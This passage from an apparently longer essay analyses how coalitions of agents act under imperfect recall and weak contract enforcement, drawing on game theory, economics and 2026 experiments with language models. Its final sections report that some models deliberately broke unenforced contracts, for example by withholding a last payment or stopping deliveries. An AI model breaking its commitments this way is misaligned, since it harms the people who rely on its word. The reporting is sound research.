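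One response is to look for a plan that the agent can't improve by changing one decision at a time. Such a plan may still be poor. In the earlier game where two agents each choose 0 or 1, a forgetful agent that reconsiders its choices separately can stay at 0 and 0, just as two separate agents can. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the first benchmark suite for such problems, which includes teams with limited communication and AI systems tested in simulations. Across 61 problems, a family of algorithms called regret matching consistently outperformed common methods at finding plans that pass a local test of this kind, often by orders of magnitude.

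*Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) identifies a new class of imperfect-recall games that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Its running example is a team of two, each with a coin. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) measures how much a player would gain from perfect memory. In the flag game, perfect memory would raise the keeper's chance of winning from 3/4 to 1, the same gain Alice and Bob get from one message.

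### What an outsider would notice

The pilot can use the flag game to test whether the player is a single agent that knows the weather in both valleys. Such an agent never misses a prize, so one miss rules it out. If Alice and Bob have only ordinary coins and can't communicate, their chance of winning 30 prizes in a row is less than one in 5,000, so a streak that long is evidence against that arrangement.

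An outsider may also see the pair turn down good offers. Suppose Alice and Bob own a cart that is worth 4 to them. Each day, a buyer who will pay 10 arrives in Alice's valley with probability one half, and another independently arrives in Bob's valley with the same probability. If both Alice and Bob sell the cart, they keep one payment, refund the other and owe a penalty of 10. Letting both sell has an expected value of ¼ × 4 + ½ × 10 + ¼ × 0 = 6. Letting only Bob sell has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, so their contract forbids Alice to sell. She therefore refuses an offer of 10 that Bob would accept. An agent that knew about both buyers would accept either offer.

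None of this is evidence of a conflict between Alice and Bob. The weighted-sum version of the claim still holds if the single agent has the same gaps in its knowledge, but the indistinguishability version fails if the single agent has all the observations.

Any agent spread over a large enough distance has such gaps. Brandenburger and La Mura note that a stock exchange typically accepts a new trade every half millisecond, while a signal between New York and Shanghai takes about 40 milliseconds even at the speed of light. A single program trading in both cities would have to act in each without the latest news from the other. The pilot in the flag game therefore can't infer from a missed prize that the two valleys have different goals, because the miss is evidence about how information travels.

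## How contracts are enforced, and what changes when enforcement is weak

After a wet forecast, Bob would rather sow sunflowers, and he holds the seed. A court could make him sow the barley that the contract requires. So could a machine that the members build to replace themselves, programs that read one another's code, or Bob's wish to keep dealing with Alice. Each works only under certain conditions, and when those conditions fail, the coalition can stop behaving like an agent with fixed Pareto weights.

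### Courts and jointly built successors

A court compares what Bob did with what he signed and punishes him if the two differ. The court has to be stronger than the members and able to observe a breach. It also has to know what they agreed to, which is why Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, describe a contract as a record of the terms that every party can see and sign. Two AIs that were stronger than any court would have nobody to enforce their contracts, like the last two blocs in Dai's scenario.

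If the members build a successor and hand it everything they own, they need no court afterwards, because nobody is left who could break the agreement. They do need to check the successor as they build it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing machine is running. Tim Freeman had suggested that an AI could prove even that by rebuilding itself from scratch while the other AI watches. Two AIs could use the same procedure to build one machine that both have approved, then shut themselves down.

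Alice's AI or Bob's AI might still cheat by keeping its assets back at the last moment. They can guard against this by programming the successor to pursue the joint goal only if both have handed over their assets. If only one does, the successor acts exactly as that AI would have acted on its own. The cheater then gains nothing that it couldn't have had without a deal.

The method assumes that each side can watch the whole construction, that neither has hidden assets or a hidden copy of itself, and that neither minds being replaced. It also assumes that an inspector can recognise an agent's goals, which is doubtful when the agent is a neural network.

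### Programs that read each other

Suppose Alice and Bob each decide whether to let the other use their spare disk space. Each gets 3 if both share and 1 if both refuse. If only one shares, that person gets 0 and the other gets 4. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 1.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changes the game so that each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Alice submits a program that shares if Bob's program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. If Bob submits the same program, both share. If he submits any other, he gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*.

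Tennenholtz extended the idea to any number of players. Each player submits a program that plays its part in an agreed plan. If one player's program differs, the others hold that player's payoff to the lowest level they can force. Any plan that gives each player at least this minimum can be an equilibrium. But if two players change their programs together, the others punish only the one listed first, so the theorem doesn't rule out the two profiting by conspiring.

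Someone also has to guarantee that the programs shown to the other players are the ones that run, and that the players take the actions the programs output. In Tennenholtz's setting, a shared computer runs everyone's program, and the members must trust it much as they would have to trust a court.

Another weakness is that the programs must match character for character, so if Bob's version has one extra space, neither cooperates. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, programs can avoid this by reasoning about what the other will do instead of comparing text. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", which cooperates only if it finds a proof, within some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate.

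Two such programs can cooperate even though each must first find a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that a statement has a proof whenever one can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true". Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. So a proof exists, and if the programs may search for long enough, they find it and cooperate.

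Ordinary programs have been bad at analysing one another's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each entry received its opponents' code, but the top finishers ignored it because analysing it was so unreliable. Language models are better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about game-playing code, and populations of model-written programs settled into approximate program equilibria.

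Conditional commitments can carry information. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which a treasure is equally likely to be at Alice's home, at Bob's home or at a third place. Each knows only whether it is at their own home, and digging takes both of them. If they can't communicate, they meet at the right place at most two-thirds of the time. In the version with commitments, each sends an agent who is either stubborn or flexible, and the agents can recognise each other's type. A stubborn agent goes to their employer's home. A flexible agent goes to the other person's home if the other agent is stubborn, and to the third place if not. Alice and Bob each send a stubborn agent when the treasure is at their own home and a flexible one when it isn't, so the agents always meet at the treasure.

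### Binding agreements that waste

Perfect enforcement doesn't guarantee a good contract. Mutual refusal remains an equilibrium of the disk-space game even when the players submit programs, because a program that always refuses is a best reply to another that always refuses.

Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem for two players. Each player may choose a *commitment device*, which determines their action in response to the other player's device, or decline to commit. If the set of devices is rich enough, every pair of average payoffs that the players could reach together can arise in equilibrium, provided it gives each player at least what they can secure alone.

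The devices must respond to each other's rules, because devices that respond to each other's final actions may fail to determine any outcome. For example, if two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

One of the paper's games shows how much the theorem permits. Alice and Bob each fight or give way:

| | Bob fights | Bob gives way |
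|---|---|---|
| Alice fights | 2 each | Alice 10, Bob 0 |
| Alice gives way | Alice 0, Bob 10 | 0 each |

Without commitments, both fight and get 2. If they bind themselves to toss a coin for who gives way, each expects 5.

They can do this without a trusted person to toss the coin. Each submits a form that names a joint lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both name the same lottery, a machine adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to draw the result. As long as Alice picks her number at random, Bob's choice of number can't influence the draw. If they name different lotteries, both play their fallback action, which is to fight.

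Now suppose both forms specify a worse lottery, in which the two fight with probability ⅔ and otherwise toss a fair coin to decide who gives way. Each expects ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 5 = 3. If Alice alone switches to the fair coin toss, the forms no longer match, the two fight, and she gets 2. So neither gains by changing only their own form, and the device enforces an agreement worth 3 each when 5 each was available. No agent that maximised a sum of their utilities with positive weights would choose that agreement.

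Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with many contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think people who can talk beforehand are fairly likely to choose the same contract. But it may not be the best one. The Pareto condition is therefore a separate assumption about how well the members bargain, and better enforcement cannot replace it.

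### Sharing without a court

People who have no court and can't read each other's minds often keep agreements because they value their future dealings. This works only if they notice breaches, care enough about the future, and know of no last occasion when they could cheat without consequences.

Suppose that each year either Alice or Bob, with equal probability, gets 1 unit of food that won't keep, and the other gets nothing. Eating x units gives a utility of √x. An agent that maximised the equally weighted sum of their utilities would always split the food in half, giving each of them √½, or about 0.71, every year. If they lived alone, each would get 1 in lucky years and 0 in the others, an average of 0.5.

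A perfectly enforceable contract would make them split equally every time. Without enforcement, the lucky member can eat everything. Suppose the other then refuses ever to share again. Let δ be the members' discount factor. The lucky member stays if

√½/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + ½δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is the value of sharing equally forever. The right side is the value of having the whole unit now and living alone afterwards. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives √½ ≥ 1 − δ/2, so equal sharing can be sustained only if δ is at least 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

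Below that, they can still share, but not equally. Take δ = 0.5, which makes all later years together count exactly as much as the present one:

| What the lucky member does | Utility now | Value of later years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the food equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Eats everything and lives alone | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Keeps 0.64 and gives 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

With the split in the bottom row, the lucky member has no reason to leave, and each member's utility averages only slightly less, at 0.7 a year instead of 0.71. But the coalition no longer behaves like a composite with fixed weights. A composite with weights wₐ and w_b would divide the food so that the ratio of Alice's utility to Bob's equals wₐ/w_b. That ratio is 0.8/0.6 when Alice is lucky and 0.6/0.8 when Bob is, so her weight would have to change from 4/3 of Bob's to 3/4 of his.

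### How far the weights move

In any situation, there is a range of relative weights at which nobody wants to leave. If the current weights are within that range, they stay the same. Otherwise, they move to the nearest end of it, which gives the member tempted to leave just enough to stay. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall worked out this general rule for wage contracts in 1988. Narayana Kocherlakota analysed risk sharing between two people in 1996, and Thomas and Worrall, with Ethan Ligon, applied the rule to whole villages in 2002.

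A change in weights therefore persists. If Alice's weight rises in a year when she is tempted to leave, and nobody is tempted the next year, she keeps the higher weight. To predict what the coalition will do today, an observer needs to know who last had to be persuaded to stay. Weights also shift when members with different priors see new evidence, but those members planned the shifts at signing because each expected to gain from them. Alice and Bob would both rather rule out their shifts, if they could bind themselves.

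Anyone who knows the members' utilities, their patience and what they could get elsewhere can still predict what the coalition will do. But the weights on their utilities now depend on options that nobody takes. If Alice gets a better offer from a neighbour and turns it down, she may eat more from then on, even though the food supply and everyone's tastes are the same as before.

### Evidence from villages and couples

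Economists can look for signs of full commitment in what people consume. If people in a village share a prior and have bound themselves to share all risks, a family's consumption should rise and fall with the village's total but not with the family's own luck. In the food example, Alice would eat half a unit every year under full commitment, whoever was lucky. With δ = 0.5 and no enforcement, she eats 0.64 in lucky years and 0.36 in the others.

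In 1994, Robert Townsend tested whether families fully insured one another in three poor farming villages in southern India, where harvests are very uncertain. He rejected full insurance statistically but found it a surprisingly good approximation. Families' consumption rose and fell together, and a family's own income, illness and unemployment had little further effect on what it consumed. In one village, landless families were less well protected than their neighbours.

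Ligon, Thomas and Worrall returned to Indian village data to test whether limited commitment could explain the gap. Their model fully explained how consumption responded to income changes over time, but failed to explain how it was distributed across households. The model therefore captured changes in the households' weights better than the levels of those weights.

The same pattern can have other causes. Cynthia Kinnan (2022) compared three explanations for incomplete insurance in Thai villages: people can walk away, they work less hard when insured, and they can hide income from their neighbours. Hidden income fitted the data best. If that is right, a court that could enforce any promise would help those villagers less than one might expect, because it couldn't see their incomes either.

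In 2007, Maurizio Mazzocco derived a test of whether married couples stick to a plan over time. Household studies of whether spouses pool their income look at only one date at a time. If a couple committed to a plan at marriage, the weight each spouse's utility gets in their decisions may depend on what they expected then, but it should not change with later news about who earns more. Using data from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, Mazzocco strongly rejected the hypothesis that couples commit in this way.

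Jeremy Lise and Ken Yamada later also rejected full commitment, using Japanese records of each spouse's spending and use of time. Alessandra Voena studied American states that began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. In those that also required an equal division of property, couples saved more and wives worked less after the reform. A couple bound by a complete contract would have had no reason to change its behavior when divorce became easier. For spouses, at least, the weights seem to depend on what each could get by leaving.

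### Buying members one at a time

To influence a single agent, an outsider has to offer it something it values more than what it gives up. If a coalition's contracts are weakly enforced, the outsider may be able to win over one member with a much smaller offer.

In a wet spring, Alice loses 9 and Bob gains 1 if they switch from barley to sunflowers. If money counts equally for both of them, an agent that gives them equal weight would switch only if the oil merchant paid more than 8. Now suppose that Bob's only penalty for breaking the contract is a fine of 5. He gains 1 from the switch, plus the merchant's payment, so he will break the contract for any payment above 4. If the merchant pays him 5, Bob gains 1 after the fine and Alice loses 9.

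A fine can be too high as well as too low. With a fine of 20, Bob refuses every offer below 19, including many that the single agent would accept. If he has to compensate Alice for her loss of 9, he accepts any offer above 8, as the single agent would. Lawyers call such payments expectation damages, and a standard argument in their favour is that people then break contracts only when the gain exceeds the harm. A court can thus reproduce the composite's response to bribes by setting damages equal to Alice's loss, but it has to know how large that loss is.

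Outsiders can break up a coalition without meaning to. In the food example, suppose a charity promises 0.04 units to anyone who lives alone and has had an unlucky year. This gives them a utility of √0.04 = 0.2, which raises the average utility of living alone to 0.6 a year. With δ = 0.5, a lucky member who eats everything and leaves gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. No rule for dividing the food can make staying worth more than about 1.58, so the sharing collapses, and both members average 0.6 instead of 0.7. Orazio Attanasio and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull showed in 2000 that public insurance can lower welfare in this way. An agent that maximised the sum of the two utilities would have kept sharing the food despite the charity's offer.

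In larger groups, a clever outsider may pay almost nothing. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each lose 10 if a road crosses their land, and they decide by majority vote. The road builder promises everyone who votes for the road 0.1, or 11 if that vote turns out to be decisive. Consider Alice's choice:

- If Bob and Carol both vote for the road, it comes anyway, and she may as well collect 0.1.
- If both vote against it, her vote changes nothing, and again she gains 0.1.
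- If they split, her vote brings the road, but 11 more than makes up for the loss of 10.

Voting for the road is always better for her, and for Bob and Carol too. All three vote for it, so nobody's vote is decisive. The builder pays 0.3 in total, and the owners lose 30. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó analysed bribes of this kind in 2007. The owners can defeat such bribes with an enforceable agreement to cast all three votes against the road unless the total payment exceeds 30. A single agent that gave the three owners equal weight would use the same threshold.

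### Threats that both members would drop

Cooperation in repeated dealings depends on threats, and a threat is weak if the members would agree to drop it. When Alice eats a whole unit, Bob is supposed to refuse to share with her ever again. But a year later, both would do better by returning to the old arrangement, which gives each of them 0.7 a year instead of 0.5. If Alice expects Bob to resume sharing on the same terms, she loses nothing by eating the whole unit, and neither does Bob when his turn comes.

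The remedy is to choose a punishment that somebody wants to carry out. Suppose that after Alice cheats, Bob gives her nothing in his lucky years until she next has a lucky year. She can then restore the old arrangement by handing over the usual 0.36. For Alice, this is exactly as bad as being alone for ever, because she receives nothing while she waits, and when her lucky year comes, keeping to the arrangement and leaving are both worth 1.5 to her. Bob gains from the punishment, so he won't agree to waive it. In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, and separately Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray, formally defined *renegotiation-proof* agreements, whose punishments the parties would not jointly agree to waive.

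The same weakness affects threats against outsiders. Suppose Alice and Bob tell a brewer that they will leave their field fallow unless he doubles the price he pays them. If he refuses, both would rather sow. A court that stops either of them from breaking their contract alone doesn't help, because it will usually let them cancel the contract if both want to. They would need an enforcer that refuses to release them even when both ask, or a successor built to carry out the threat, with no members left to reconsider.

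The brewer can't conclude from their retreat that he is facing two people, because a single agent that was free to change its mind would also back down. The retreat only rules out a single agent that can commit itself in advance.

### Language models with enforced contracts

Two experiments from 2026 tested how AI agents handle contracts, one with automatic enforcement and one without any.

Wyse and colleagues built the first, a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of sixteen squares, most of them red or blue, and give up a chip of the square's colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and both also get two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can reach the goal alone, on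 another 20 neither can, and on the remaining 40 only the red player can.

In the main version, the players trade promises. One agrees to pay for some of the other's later steps, but may fail to do so when the time comes. Each of six language models played against a copy of itself: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, two of Meta's LLaMA models (Scout and Maverick) and two sizes of Qwen-3 (30B and 235B). Without contracts, the models failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3 30B.

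The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. A coded trading contract lists the squares that each will pay for, and the program transfers the chips automatically. A coded points contract transfers part of the score at the end. With a natural-language contract, another model reads the whole negotiation before each move and decides whether the agreement covers it. Each game's joint score is a fraction of the highest total the two players could have reached:

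| Contract | Joint score when players trade promises | Joint score when players swap chips at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Coded trading | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Coded points | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Natural language | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The coded trading contract helped much more when trade depended on promises than when chips changed hands at once, as one would expect if its benefit came mainly from enforcement.

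Enforcement errors had little to do with the failure of the natural-language contract, because the judging model made only 3 mistakes in 1,155 approved moves. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both kinds of trading contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so players still had to trade for the rest. With a natural-language contract, they treated the incomplete contract as if it were complete and traded less. When they declined a trade, they cited the contract as their reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under the coded contract.

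Even with automatic transfers, the pairs fell 11% short of the joint score that a competent single agent would have reached. Enforcement also didn't ensure that both players benefited. On the boards where only the red player could finish alone, the coded trading contract raised the blue player's score by 68% but didn't significantly change the red player's. Both players scored more than they could have alone in only 6% of those games.

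The models were small or older, and each played against a copy of itself, mostly once per board. Copies of one model may agree more easily than different models would, and the game has only two players and no unexpected events. The comparison between contracts is more reliable than the absolute scores.

### Language models that can break their word

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) studied three newer models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In their simulation, ContractSim, nothing enforces the contract between a caterer and a customer. The caterer agrees to deliver dishes over eleven weeks that alternate between payments and deliveries. Ingredient prices may change, food may spoil, and ingredient deliveries may fall short.

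In the negotiation stage, the models reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. About 15% of these contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. In environments without randomness, some contracts were Pareto-optimal or close to it. In one of the two most uncertain environments, only 3 of the 9 pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, and a simple program that made gradual concessions did better. The models rarely added clauses for shortages or price rises unless the researchers told them to.

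To study contract performance separately, Sajja and colleagues gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and told them to maximise their own utility. The other party was a program, which in the main comparison kept the contract for as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. As caterers, Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in 16% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Claude Opus 5 in 42%. A program designed to comply whenever it reasonably could failed to do so in 2.8% of games because of bad luck with supplies. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived.

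The theory of limited commitment predicts trouble at that point because, after the final delivery, the customer has nothing more to gain from the caterer by paying. Similarly, one Claude Opus 5 caterer deliberately stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the caterers'.

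When the researchers told the models not to break the contract first, or told them they would deal with the same party again, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, and the models earned less. With both instructions, customers' earnings fell towards the compliant program's, and caterers' earnings fell well below the program's.

The results cover three models playing games without courts, reputations or renegotiation. Most of the games were about catering, though the models behaved similarly when the researchers described the same problem as hotel cleaning or AI hosting. The models breached often when their only instruction was to maximise their own utility, and adding a single sentence to that instruction greatly reduced the breaches. A coalition of such agents could be much more reliable than the 90% figure suggests, but that would depend on instructions that each member's owner can rewrite,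 and an owner whose agent earns more by breaking contracts has a reason to leave the sentence out.
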